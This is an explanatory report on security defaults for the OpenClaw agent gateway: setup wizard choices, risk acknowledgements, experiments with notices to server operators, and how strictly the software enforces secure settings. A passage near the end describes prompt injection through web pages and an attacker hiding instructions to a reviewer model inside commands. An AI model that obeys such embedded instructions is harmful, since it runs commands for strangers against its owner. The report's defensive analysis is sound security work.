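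Running the wizard again does not restore the safe values either, because it offers the existing configuration as the default unless the user asks for a reset. Dana would find the network binding already selected, and pressing Enter would keep the gateway open.

The defaults can also change between releases. By late November 2026, new users got a guided flow that gets a real reply from the chosen model before configuring the gateway and everything else. The detailed network choices moved to what OpenClaw now calls the classic wizard. Between July and November, the tool profile for new local installations also changed from "coding" to "full", according to OpenClaw's *Onboarding (macOS app)*. A user who accepted every default in July therefore got a different agent from one who did so in November, although OpenClaw notes that the full profile does not itself grant permission to run commands.

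### How OpenClaw asks users to accept the risk

On the first run, the July wizard asks the user to confirm they understand that agents are powerful and full system access is risky. If the user declines, setup stops. If the user accepts, the wizard stores the time in the configuration as `wizard.securityAcknowledgedAt`, and later runs skip the question. The stored value doesn't identify who accepted.

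The setup wizard asks users to accept the risk before the network and messaging steps, when they have not yet decided who will be able to reach the agent. Someone who keeps the gateway on loopback answers the same question as someone who opens it to a whole office. Facebook's developers acted on Infer's findings when the findings appeared as comments on a change they were making, but this warning appears before the user has made any change to reconsider.

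An unattended installation cannot prompt a user to accept the risks, so OpenClaw exits with an error unless the command includes the flag `--accept-risk`. OpenClaw's *CLI automation* explains that such an installation can write credentials and set up a background service without a prompt, so the flag serves as the explicit acknowledgement. If a company runs the command from a script on 50 machines, all 50 acknowledgements come from one person's decision.

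The developers have revised the notice at least twice. Clawspiral's *OpenClaw 2026.4.1-beta.1 Pre-Release* (2026) reports that an April 2026 pre-release added a yellow banner, section headings and bulleted checklists. OpenClaw's August release notes, *v2026.8.1*, list plainer security guidance among the changes. Neither source reports an effect on users. In the Chrome experiment, plainer text alone made little difference. The new design worked by highlighting a safe alternative, but the only alternative in OpenClaw's notice is to cancel the installation.

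Some new users may not see the security notice. On a fresh Mac, the app now prepares its software, starts a gateway and connects a model automatically. OpenClaw's guide to the Mac app lists reading the notice as a step in manual setup, which opens if the user chooses it or if automatic setup fails. During automatic setup, the user may see macOS prompts about opening a downloaded app, finding devices on the local network and accepting incoming connections. Allowing these changes neither the gateway's binding nor its authentication, though a user could easily mistake them for the agent's own security settings.

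### Manual and automated setup of encrypted web servers

No published experiment appears to compare people who configure an agent by hand with people who use a wizard. The closest evidence comes from HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. An administrator setting up HTTPS has to obtain a certificate that proves the site's identity, install it, and choose which encryption methods the server accepts. A server with weak settings can still appear to work, as can an agent with an open gateway.

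In a laboratory study, *"I Have No Idea What I'm Doing"*, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017) asked 28 people with relevant technical knowledge to set up HTTPS on a web server. The participants had serious difficulty, and many ended up with weak configurations. Seven experienced security auditors, interviewed separately, recognised the same problems from their work. The researchers concluded that the process was too complex even for people proficient in the field, and that servers should have stronger security by default.

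Certbot automates much of this work. It obtains a free certificate from the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt, edits the web server's configuration and can renew the certificate later. In a laboratory study, *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2019) had 31 participants set up HTTPS both with Certbot and through a traditional certificate authority. Certbot was easier to use and led to more secure servers. Differences in skill between participants could not explain this result, because everyone used both methods.

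Certbot also asks users to accept terms of service, but the configuration it wrote is a far more plausible reason for the improvement. The two experiments suggest that technical skill is a poor substitute for a tool that writes good settings. This matters for agents because their owners are often technical.

Agent setup is harder to automate, though. Nearly every public website needs the same thing from HTTPS, so Certbot's developers could choose most settings in advance, but the right binding for an agent depends on which devices its owner wants to use. Participants who used Certbot also had no reason to resist a secure configuration, because their websites still worked. Dana does have a reason, because the secure binding stops the laptop from connecting.

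### Why a default can work without being understood

A preselected safe option lets the user skip most of the six steps from warning to lasting repair, including running a check, noticing a finding, understanding it and changing anything. If the option stays in place, the gateway is closed, even if the user does not know what network binding is.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*. The studies compared how many people ended up with an option when it was preselected and when they had to choose it. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations. For a choice between two options, a common conversion to an odds ratio is

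ln(odds ratio) = *d* × π / √3.

By this formula, if half of people choose an option unprompted, about 77 per cent will end up with it when it is preselected.

The effect of defaults varied a great deal between studies. It was larger when people took the default as a recommendation, or saw it as something they already had and would give up by changing it. Both could happen in a setup wizard. A beginner may reasonably assume that the developers preselected loopback for a good reason. Defaults also save effort, which matters more when the user is on the eighth question and wants to start chatting.

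The true average may be much smaller, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a larger collection of experiments on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from the original analysis's 0.43 to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise the invented 50 per cent only to about 52.

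That correction makes 0.68 look too high, but it covers all kinds of nudge, including reminders and labels, so it does not show that defaults have almost no effect. Unlike most of the defaults in these studies, QuickStart does not ask about the binding at all. A user who wants a different value has to choose another flow or change the setting later, so the share who keep loopback is probably higher than an average across pension plans, consumer purchases and environmental choices would suggest.

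These averages cannot predict how someone behaves when the default prevents what they want to do. Dana knows the laptop has to connect, whichever answer is preselected. Users also keep bad defaults, such as plain-text credentials and a disabled sandbox, for the same reasons they keep good ones.

### When users write their own limits

A wizard could instead ask users to state what the agent may do. Yan tested this in August 2026 with three groups, totaling 113 people from outside the software industry. The first group, described earlier, approved each of the assistant's 18 actions one at a time. In the second, a model reviewed the actions, allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something,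 and reading private information.

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest of the seven actions that went beyond the user's request.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

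After adjustment, the blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower for people who wrote rules than for people who approved each action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rule-writers and the model-reviewed group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small to be statistically significant once the time spent writing the rules was included.

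The rules did little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 (two thirds).

Broad categories explain part of this. Someone who wants the assistant to book a taxi but not buy a lounge pass cannot express that with one rule about spending. But in the private-information category, both actions were overreach. Choosing "never" would not have blocked anything legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know when they wrote the rule that both actions would be overreach, and they may have thought it prudent to keep the decision open.

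It is less clear why the rule-writers approved so much when prompted. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 rule-writers who saw the prompt agreed (74 per cent), compared with 12 of 34 (35 per cent) in the group asked to approve every action. The first figure is inflated because the most cautious rule-writers had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. But even across all 35 rule-writers, the assistant read the messages in 19 cases (54 per cent), including two with an "allow" rule. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's design cannot test that.

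Assignment was not fully random, because some of the rule-writers joined later, when the study was recruiting only for that group. Among participants from the randomised phase, the gap between the rule-writers and those who approved each action was similar, at 25 points, although only 16 of these participants had written rules. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake.

Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, including those who blocked the least. The developers of a setup wizard would therefore learn little about safety by asking users whether they feel in control.

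A strict rule also works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. In a separate test, Yan had a model sort tools into categories from their descriptions and then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4 per cent of those they should have allowed. A rule about network binding is much easier to enforce, because the software only has to check whether the gateway listens on other interfaces.

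The experiment is evidence against presenting "ask" as the safe middle option in an agent wizard. Choosing "ask" means the user will face the decision again later, while the agent is in the middle of a task. Yan suggests showing users examples of the requests a rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules once a pattern appears, such as always allowing messages to one recipient.

### Whether an acknowledgement changes behaviour

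An acknowledgement may lead some people to cancel the installation, and others to move it to a spare computer or read the security guide before going on. OpenClaw's developers could measure these effects by showing the acknowledgement to a random half of new users and comparing how many in each half finish the installation, and how many later have a sandbox or a wide binding. No such test appears to exist.

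Without one, the design gives little reason to expect a large effect. The user has already decided to install the agent and may have spent some time getting it to run. The notice concerns agents in general, so it doesn't identify a setting to change, and accepting it changes no settings. A user who refuses it cannot use the agent, whereas the people in the phishing study had another way to reach Amazon or eBay.

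NVIDIA combined advice with a risk acknowledgement in its guide to a hands-on OpenClaw session at its GTC conference. It tells participants to use dedicated test accounts, enable only vetted skills, and remove OpenClaw and revoke its credentials when they finish. It then has them acknowledge that they are responsible for what happens, and disclaims its own liability. Participants can act on the advice, for example by creating a test account, while the acknowledgement assigns responsibility if they don't.

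OpenClaw's acknowledgement similarly seems to work mainly as a record of consent. It is fair to tell people before they install a program that it can read their files, and a user who accepts has less reason to complain of being misled. But developers should not count the acknowledgement as protection, especially when the stored acceptance time may come from a flag in someone else's script.

A question could be more effective if the wizard asked it when the user makes the choice that creates the risk. When Dana selects the network binding, the wizard could ask whether the agent should accept connections from this computer only, from Dana's own devices over a private network, or from every device on the home network. Dana would then learn what the setting does while choosing it, and the second option would provide the access Dana wants without the exposure. Certbot's success suggests that the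 wizard should also carry out the chosen option, since instructions for setting up a private network would leave the difficult part to the user.

### Copied commands and one-click deployment

Many people install an agent by following someone else's instructions, which often tell them how to answer the wizard. In *Install a local-first AI agent*, NVIDIA asks readers to read the disclaimer and accept it only if they agree, before choosing Quick start. Codecademy, an online programming school, reduces the same step to "confirm you want to continue" in a list of installer prompts. Readers who are copying answers from a list have little reason to stop and read the disclaimer.

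Intel's guide has a table showing what to select at each step of the wizard, and it tells readers to install OpenClaw 2026.5.6. Fixing the version keeps the instructions accurate, but anyone who follows them in December gets software from before the August release, which began to stop network installations that lack authentication. Intel has in effect chosen these users' defaults and may never revisit them.

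Copying setup commands can also work in the user's favour. OpenClaw's automation guide from July contains 14 example commands for setting up an installation, most of them for different model providers. All 14 include `--accept-risk`, so a reader who copies one acknowledges the risk without seeing a question. The acknowledgement probably does nothing for the reader's security, but 13 of the commands also explicitly bind the gateway to loopback, which keeps other machines out. OpenClaw's *Onboard*, the reference page for the same command, includes a few examples that leave out the required flag. Anyone who copies those should get an error and will most likely add the flag to clear it.

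Hosted deployment can remove the wizard entirely. E2B, a company that rents out isolated cloud machines, publishes a script that starts the gateway on all network interfaces so that E2B's own proxy can reach it, protected by a token. OpenClaw normally blocks a new browser until the owner approves it as a device. E2B's script checks every two seconds for a waiting request and approves the first one it finds. Access still requires the token, but no person decides whether to trust the device.

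Klaus sells a ready-made OpenClaw on a cloud machine. According to the company's pitch in Y Combinator's *Klaus*, customers do not have to create API keys or run commands, and the agent has no access to personal data by default. Customers rely on the company's configuration, much as chatbot users do. A beginner may be safer with a well-chosen configuration than with a setup wizard, but a mistake by the company may affect every customer, and few of them will have the access or the knowledge to run an audit that would find it.

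## Security notices sent to server operators

Someone who never runs an audit can still learn about an open gateway if an outsider finds it and tells them. Researchers have tested such notices with other software by scanning the internet for a fault, writing to the people responsible for the affected machines, and scanning again over the following weeks. When they withhold the notice from a randomly chosen control group, the later scans show how many repairs the notice caused. Nobody appears to have measured how many repairs an agent audit causes. The server trials are a useful substitute because the operators run real systems and can be harmed by a bad repair.

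An owner who runs `openclaw security audit` has asked for the result and knows where it comes from, whereas a server operator gets an unexpected email from a stranger who has already checked the server and found a fault. *Make notifications great again*, a study of notices about misconfigured nameservers, lists the ways such a notice can fail. The sender may not find the right person, and the recipient may distrust, overlook or misunderstand the message.

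### Heartbleed and exposed industrial controls

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. Three weeks later, researchers collected contact addresses for networks that still had vulnerable servers and divided the contacts at random into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Eight days after the first mailing, 39.5 per cent of contacts in the first group had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8 per cent in the second group, which had not yet been emailed. The second group then caught up, and both reached about 57 per cent.

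One way to compare such campaigns is to ask how many notices it takes to get one repair that would not have happened anyway. If *r*(notified) and *r*(control) are the shares repaired in the two groups, the answer is

1 / (*r*(notified) − *r*(control)).

For Heartbleed, about eight notices led to one additional fix after eight days. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about the flaw and had started fixing it. When asked why some of their machines were still vulnerable, they mostly said they did not control those machines or their own scans had missed them. A notice can therefore help people who know about a danger but don't know which of their machines it affects.

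Many operators also did only part of the repair. The patch fixed the vulnerability, but an attacker might already have copied the private key for the site's certificate, so both needed replacing. Only about a tenth of the vulnerable popular websites replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 per cent of those reused the old key. Dana, the invented owner whose token was in a readable file, could make the same mistake by fixing the file's permissions and keeping the token.

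*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested notices about less famous faults. The fault closest to an open agent gateway was industrial control equipment that anyone on the internet could reach, much of it without even basic authentication. The most effective notice was a detailed email to the contact address registered for the network. After two weeks, three times as many of its recipients had repaired something as in the control group. The same kind of email also worked for servers whose firewalls were stricter on the internet protocol IPv4 than on its successor, IPv6. But at most 18 per cent of contacts repaired anything for any fault, and many of those repaired only some of their machines.

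Notices had no measurable effect on the third fault, which attackers were already exploiting to make servers flood other people's networks with traffic. The operators of these servers had received similar notices before, and the attacks mainly hurt other people.

Asking the US government's response team to pass the warnings on did not help either, and Li and colleagues suspect that the team never forwarded them. Six operators with mismatched firewalls replied that the difference was deliberate. Like the owner of an open family chat, they had received an accurate finding that they considered irrelevant.

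### Where notices get lost

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes an early campaign to notify owners of vulnerable websites. Only 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8 per cent) reached their recipients. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40 per cent of the time, but 74.5 per cent of the web applications were still exploitable after a month.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), followed notices through more of the steps. They wrote to the owners of over 20,000 websites that either ran an outdated version of WordPress, the publishing software, or had left a Git folder publicly readable, which can reveal a site's source code and any passwords in it. Five of the six versions of the email linked to a detailed report, and one of those five also included an image that let the researchers see when somebody opened the email.

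| Sites sent the version with the image | Readable Git folder | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Notified | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Opened the email | 490 | 642 |
| Also opened the report | 129 | 96 |
| Also fixed the fault | 96 | 32 |

The largest drop-off happened before recipients opened the email. Some of it is a measurement error, because the tracking image missed people whose mail program blocks pictures. But spam filters clearly played a part. The researchers detected an opened email at 10 per cent of the Git sites whose mail went through Google and 45 per cent of those that used Microsoft.

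Most people who opened the email ignored the report. Several survey respondents said a link from an unfamiliar university looked like phishing. Yet 24 per cent of Git owners who opened only the email fixed the fault, against 13 per cent of the control group, so the short message was probably enough for some of them. This is a good reason to put the essential facts in the warning itself.

Across all versions of the email, about 24 per cent of the notified Git sites were safe after six weeks, or one extra repair for every nine notices. About 17 per cent of WordPress sites were safe with a notice and 14 per cent without, or one extra repair for every 40 or so notices. Stock and colleagues suspect that many of the WordPress sites had little or no maintenance. Owners who fixed WordPress after reading the report had last changed their site's content 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115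 days for those who read it and did nothing. People who open security reports are probably more diligent than the rest, so getting everyone to open one would not produce the repair rate seen among those who already do.

More personal contact did not solve the problem. The researchers spent about 60 hours trying to reach the unresponsive owners of 364 sites by telephone, letter, web form, social media and hand-collected email addresses. Telephoning the owners of Git sites worked best, leading a quarter of them to open the report. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contact details at scale as a challenge for researchers.

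### Legal pressure and help with the repair

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, got far better results when they notified website owners about a different kind of fault. They looked for German websites that used Google Analytics, a service that records visits, but had not turned on the option that shortens visitors' network addresses before Google stores them. A German court had ruled that leaving the option off violated data protection law. The researchers collected postal and email addresses by hand from the contact pages that German law requires, and ended up with 4,594 owners.

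The researchers then randomly varied the message. It came by letter or email, from a private citizen, a computer science group or a law group. It described the fault as harmful to visitors' privacy, as a breach of European data protection law, or as a breach that could lead to a fine. Owners who had not fixed the fault after a month got a reminder.

After two months, 56.6 per cent of notified owners had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2 per cent of the control group. That is about one extra repair for every two notices. The repair rate was 33.9 per cent for the weakest combination of medium, sender and message, an email from computer scientists about privacy, and 76.3 per cent for a letter from the law group about the legal breach.

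The argument in the notice made the biggest difference. Before the reminders, 30 per cent of owners who read about privacy had made the repair, compared with 43 per cent of those who read about the law and 50 per cent of those who also read about fines. By the end, the repair rate was 11 percentage points higher for letters than for emails, and about six points higher for notices from the law group than for those from the computer scientists.

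Owners rated messages from the private citizen as the least trustworthy but acted on them about as often as on those from the computer scientists. Maass and colleagues suggest that some recipients feared the citizen was preparing a legal complaint.

They also credit the reminder, because 29.7 per cent of the sites that still had the fault when it went out were later fixed. But every owner of such a site was due to get one, so the trial cannot show how many would have acted without it. Li and colleagues did randomise a second notice and found no effect. Frequent messages also have a drawback, since by the end of the German study some recipients recognised the sender and no longer read closely. A few mistook a survey invitation for another notice and asked why they were hearing about a fault they had already fixed.

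The notices pointed to a free web page, run by the same researchers under another name, where owners could test their site. Nearly half of the owners used it, including 67.6 per cent of those who made the repair and 19.8 per cent of those who did not. Owners who intend to fix a site have more reason to test it, so this gap does not prove that the page caused repairs. An earlier experiment that Maass and colleagues cite found no significant difference between offering and withholding such a tool. The page may still have helped owners trust the notices by letting them check a stranger's claim themselves.

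Of the notified owners who fixed the problem, 36 per cent removed Google Analytics altogether. Almost a fifth of survey respondents had not known it was on their site. Some people who installed an agent in early 2026 and lost interest may be in a similar position, and for them the best fix is to uninstall the agent.

The repairs also lasted. Seven months after the study ended, only 3.5 per cent of the corrected sites had the fault again. However, the researchers had chosen a fault that, unlike Dana's network binding, no owner had a reason to keep.

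### Cutting off the connection

Internet providers can restrict a customer's connection as well as send a notice. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a European provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai. This malware takes over cameras, routers and other household equipment, often by trying factory-set passwords. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive an email, a restricted connection or, for the first 14 days, no notice.

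Customers with a restricted connection could reach only 41 permitted sites, such as online banking and antivirus tools. Any other web address led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it, and the provider emailed them the same information. To regain full access, customers only had to fill in a form saying what they had done, which the provider did not verify. The provider withdrew this option from customers it had to restrict repeatedly within a month.

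| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Restricted connection | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

The difference in cleanup rates between the email group and the control group amounts to about one customer. A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit of ten percentage points, so it does not show that email is useless. Cleanup was common even without a notice, probably in part because restarting a device removes Mirai. But restarting does not fix the weak password, and in the laboratory most devices were reinfected within an hour. The researchers could not explain why so few customers' devices were reinfected.

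The restriction could have worked by making people read the notice or by giving them a reason to act on it. Interviews suggest that reading mattered. All 18 interviewed customers from the restricted group remembered reading the message, compared with six of 16 from the email group. If reading alone explained the restricted group's 18-point gain over no notice, an email that 38 per cent of people read should have produced a gain of about seven points. The observed gain was three points, which is compatible with seven given how small the groups were. Separating the two effects would require another group that had to read the page but could resume browsing immediately.

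Email appeared more effective in a second study with a European provider, *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019). The study followed 1,688 customers whose equipment answered certain network queries from anyone, which attackers can exploit to flood other networks. The provider sent notices about each fault on one day a week and could restrict only a limited number of connections, so chance largely determined who got which treatment. The fault disappeared for 87 per cent of customers whose connections were restricted, 76 per cent of those who got only an email, and over half of those who received no notice.

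In that study, most of the improvement over no notice came with the email, and the restriction added 11 points. The comparison may understate the benefit of a notice, because equipment that was reachable every day was more likely to appear in the scan before a notification day than equipment that was only occasionally online, and less likely to vanish from the scans on its own.

Restrictions can work even when people misunderstand the problem. In the Mirai study, about a third of the restricted customers mentioned running a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. They took longer than the others to get rid of the infection, but about 90 per cent of them had done so within two weeks. Many customers had also unplugged a device. Similarly, the browser warning led people to behave more safely without much improving their understanding.

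Some customers who were running small businesses over a home connection said they had lost money as a result. In the second study, about 11 per cent of notified customers complained about the disruption, and 16 per cent were unwilling to make the repair because they did not want to change how they used their equipment. An agent owner who needs remote access might well be unwilling for the same reason.

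### Notices to owners of exposed agents

No published trial appears to have measured how many owners of exposed AI services or self-hosted agents make repairs after being notified. National response teams, hosting companies and scanning organisations could send such notices. Shadowserver, a non-profit that gives network operators daily reports on compromised and vulnerable machines, supplied the lists for both studies with internet providers.

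The internet or hosting provider is probably the best sender for these notices. A scan reveals a gateway's network address but usually not its owner, and the registered contact for that address is often the provider. The provider knows who the customer is, has a working way to reach them, and can restrict the connection if they don't respond. Researchers could instead leave a message in an open control interface, where the owner would probably see it, but they would have to use the access they are warning about.

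A trial could follow the Heartbleed design and notify a random half of owners at once and the other half a week later. A longer delay would be hard to justify when strangers may be able to run commands on the machine. Afterwards, the researchers would need to distinguish gateways that owners had closed from those that were offline or had moved to a new address. They could not observe most other settings in an agent audit, since a missing sandbox or an unsafe approval rule is usually invisible from outside.

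### What carries over to a local audit

Most notices that failed in these campaigns did so because of problems that a local audit does not have. An audit needs no contact address, does not have to get past a spam filter, and comes from software the owner chose to install. Between a third and three quarters of the people who had read a report fixed the fault, and this is the more relevant comparison for audits. Owners who run an audit unprompted may fix faults at least as often when the repair is easy.

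Some of the distrust could return if the findings arrive by chat. A message saying that the agent is insecure and asking the owner to follow a link or run a command looks much like phishing, and someone who has taken over the agent could send the same message. The message could instead name the setting and tell the owner to confirm the finding by typing the ordinary audit command on the machine itself.

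The success of the legal letters applies only partly to self-audits. A company whose agent handles customers' data may have legal duties that an audit could mention, but a hobbyist like Dana probably doesn't face a fine for a badly configured gateway.

In the German trial, most fixes after the first notice came within seven to ten days, and in the trial by Li and colleagues the effect of the notices also faded within days. If agent owners behave similarly, repeating the same line is unlikely to get them to fix a finding that has stayed open for two weeks. At that point, the software could offer help with the repair or prompt the owner to confirm whether the setting is intentional.

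Agent developers could also offer a public test page like the German researchers' one, which would try to reach the visitor's own gateway from outside. This would fill a gap in the local audit for people who would never run a port scan, and they could repeat the test after the repair.

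## Secure defaults that the software enforces

An internet provider can restrict a customer's connection until the customer deals with an infected camera. Agent developers have similar power because their code determines whether a gateway starts, which connections it accepts and which settings exist. They can set a safe default or, more strictly, remove a dangerous option.

### Four degrees of enforcement

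| Degree | What an owner must do to get the risky setting | Example in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Change a value | Loopback binding on an ordinary host |
| Override with an alarming name | Set an option labelled as dangerous | `dangerouslyAllowHostHeaderOriginFallback` |
| Refusal to start | Go without the agent, or change its code | Network binding without authentication |
| Removal of the option | Run an old version, or change the code | Turning off device authentication |

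A safe default protects owners who leave the setting alone, as most people do with defaults in general. On an ordinary host, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, although accounts differ on how the earliest versions behaved. An owner can change this with one edit to `gateway.bind`, and the gateway still starts with the wider binding if it has a token or password. Dana, the invented owner, opened a gateway to the whole home network this way.

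If a risky setting has an alarming name, the owner has to write out the warning to turn it on. OpenClaw lists 16 settings with "dangerously" in their names, one of which no longer has any effect. The example in the table concerns the control interface, which normally accepts browser connections only from web origins the owner has approved. With the override on, the gateway relies on the host name in the request, which an attacker may be able to influence. Several other overrides let the agent recognise chat users by name, which is easier to copy than an account number.

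Setting names that contain "dangerously" also warn anyone who later reads the file or finds the setting in a tutorial. But OpenClaw does not name its risky settings consistently. Neither `gateway.bind: "lan"` nor `tools.exec.mode: "full"`, which lets the agent run any command, sounds dangerous. The audit's finding for insecure flags covers six kinds of setting, and only one has "dangerously" in its name. No published test appears to show whether such names deter people from using the settings.

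Developers can also make an override inconvenient to keep. OpenClaw normally refuses unencrypted connections to some private host names. An owner can allow them only by setting an environment variable for the connecting program, not in the configuration file, so the exception does not spread when someone copies the file.

Refusing to start works best when the program can detect the fault with certainty. OpenClaw can check whether a gateway bound to the network has a secret, and the owner can fix a missing secret by adding one or returning to loopback. The gateway also rejects the literal words "undefined" and "null" as secrets. Scripts often produce these words when they fail to fill in a value, so the rule catches a mistake that would otherwise look like a password.

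A gateway with a token or password rejects requests from an unknown reverse proxy on the same machine but keeps running. Over an ordinary web connection, it returns the error `proxy_attribution_required`. Over the persistent connections that the control interface uses, the response also identifies the setting the owner needs to configure.

The strongest way to enforce a secure default is to remove the insecure option. The `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth` option used to let a browser open the control interface without identifying itself as an approved device. According to OpenClaw, the option now does nothing, and `openclaw doctor --fix` deletes it from old configuration files. Users who copy it from an old tutorial therefore no longer weaken their gateway.

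The developers also removed one reason for wanting the option. The control interface now creates a browser's identity with code that works even on pages without HTTPS, so owners who have not set up encryption can approve a device and get access without giving up the check. OpenClaw still recommends HTTPS because others on the network could read an unencrypted secret.

### The plugin scan that briefly blocked installation

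OpenClaw has moved between these degrees in how it treats plugins. Until the end of March 2026, if a scan of a plugin's code failed during installation, OpenClaw showed a warning and continued installing. The security company Rapid7's entry on the problem, *CVE-2026-41377*, classes this as a vulnerability that attackers could exploit when operators proceeded despite the visible warning. The entry therefore treats a warning that people could ignore as a fault in the software, regardless of the operator's responsibility.

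According to OpenClaw, critical findings and failed scans began to block installation with the 31 March release. The rule covered plugins and the dependencies of skills installed through the gateway. To install anyway, an owner had to add `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` to the command.

The block lasted about two months. Harmless test files inside plugins could trigger it until the developers excluded them from the scan. By May, OpenClaw described the override as an emergency option for false positives. In June, OpenClaw's *2026.6.2* release notes announced that an "operator install policy" would replace enforcement by the scanner. The override still exists, but OpenClaw's *Install plugins* describes it as having no effect.

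The install policy can allow a plugin, warn about it or block it. If the policy warns, an owner at a terminal has to type the plugin's name to continue, and a script has to include a flag acknowledging the warning. No flag overrides a block. For an organisation that maintains a policy, this is stricter than the March rule, but an ordinary owner may not have a policy.

OpenClaw provides some protection even without a policy. Before installing a community plugin from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, the software checks the registry's security record and refuses releases that the registry has blocked. If the record is marked "Review", the software prints the outcome and continues. The owner has to confirm the source of plugins from most other places. The deep audit still includes a local scan of plugin code, but it runs only when the owner requests it, and the scan's results are only advisory.

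The retreat seems reasonable if the scanner often stopped harmless plugins, though OpenClaw gives no false-alarm rate. A scan for "dangerous code" is more likely to be wrong than a check for a missing token, because it has to judge what the code might do. Frequent false alarms also give owners practice at overriding the check.

### Commands that run without approval

Developers can also loosen a default. On 2 April 2026, two days after the plugin rule arrived, OpenClaw's developers made it run commands without asking by default, on the gateway's machine and on nodes (other machines paired with it). OpenClaw's name for this setting is "YOLO mode". Owners who had never chosen a mode presumably got the looser one when they updated.

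OpenClaw's stated reason for skipping prompts by default is that a gateway serves one trusted operator, or a group whose members trust each other. For a single operator, the project describes the absence of prompts as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself." Its blog post *Safer Than YOLO* adds that skipping prompts makes commands fast, which is useful for trusted automation and for agents inside an external sandbox. The post also concedes that the mode is "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use", but the developers kept the default and stressed that owners should remain free to choose.

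The behaviour of Anthropic's testers supports part of this position, since asking about everything by default might protect owners less than it appears to. But even if the owner is trusted, a stranger can still use a web page or document to manipulate the model into running a command.

The blog post introduced an intermediate setting called `auto`. Commands on the owner's allowlist run immediately. A reviewer model checks any other command, along with details such as the folder it would run in, and can allow it once. If the reviewer is unsure, fails to answer in time or cannot interpret the command, OpenClaw asks a person. The owner can choose a stronger model for reviewing than for the agent's everyday work. The developers instruct the reviewer to treat the command as untrusted text, because an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer inside it.

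OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes a later version of `auto`, in which the reviewer can also refuse a command and give the agent a reason, so that the agent can look for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, the gateway asks a person. OpenClaw recommends `auto` for coding agents that need useful access to the machine, but owners still have to turn it on. The blog post gives no figures for how many dangerous commands the reviewer lets through.

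### An internet-wide scan for missing authentication

The broadest evidence on defaults and exposure comes from server software. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) examined 25 open-source applications, the five with the most GitHub stars in each of five categories: build systems, content management, cluster management, control panels and notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code). In 18 of the 25, an outsider could take control through an interface without authentication, at least in some versions or configurations. Nine of these were insecure by default, four had been insecure by default in older versions, and five became insecure only if someone changed a setting or exposed a port.

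These applications are built to run code, and without authentication they run it for anyone who connects. An attacker therefore needs no exploit, as with an open agent gateway. Updating does not help if the latest version also lacks authentication.

On 3 June 2021, the researchers scanned about 3.5 billion internet addresses in 22 hours. They found 2.5 million hosts running one of the 18 applications, and 4,221 of those hosts lacked authentication. To stay within the law, they requested pages but did not run commands or guess passwords, so an installation with the password "admin" counted as protected.

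| Product | Default | Hosts found | Without authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynote | Insecure | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| Docker | Insecure | 893 | 657 (73.6%) |
| Hadoop | Insecure | 923 | 556 (60.2%) |
| Nomad | Insecure | 1,231 | 729 (59.2%) |
| Zeppelin | Insecure | 1,033 | 82 (7.9%) |
| GoCD | Insecure | 587 | 36 (6.1%) |
| Drupal | Insecure until setup ends | 65,414 | 258 (0.4%) |
| Grav | Insecure until setup ends | 2,617 | 4 (0.2%) |
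| WordPress | Insecure until setup ends | 1,462,625 | 345 (under 0.1%) |
| Jenkins | Secure since 2016 | 2,440 | 80 (3.3%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | Secure since 2016 | 9,549 | 313 (3.3%) |
| Joomla | Setup secured in 2017 | 50,274 | 16 (under 0.1%) |
| Adminer | Secure since 2018 | 6,621 | 3 (under 0.1%) |
| Jupyter Lab | Secure | 1,369 | 53 (3.9%) |
| Consul | Secure | 9,447 | 190 (2.0%) |
| phpMyAdmin | Secure | 184,968 | 396 (0.2%) |
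| Kubernetes | Secure | 706,235 | 495 (0.1%) |
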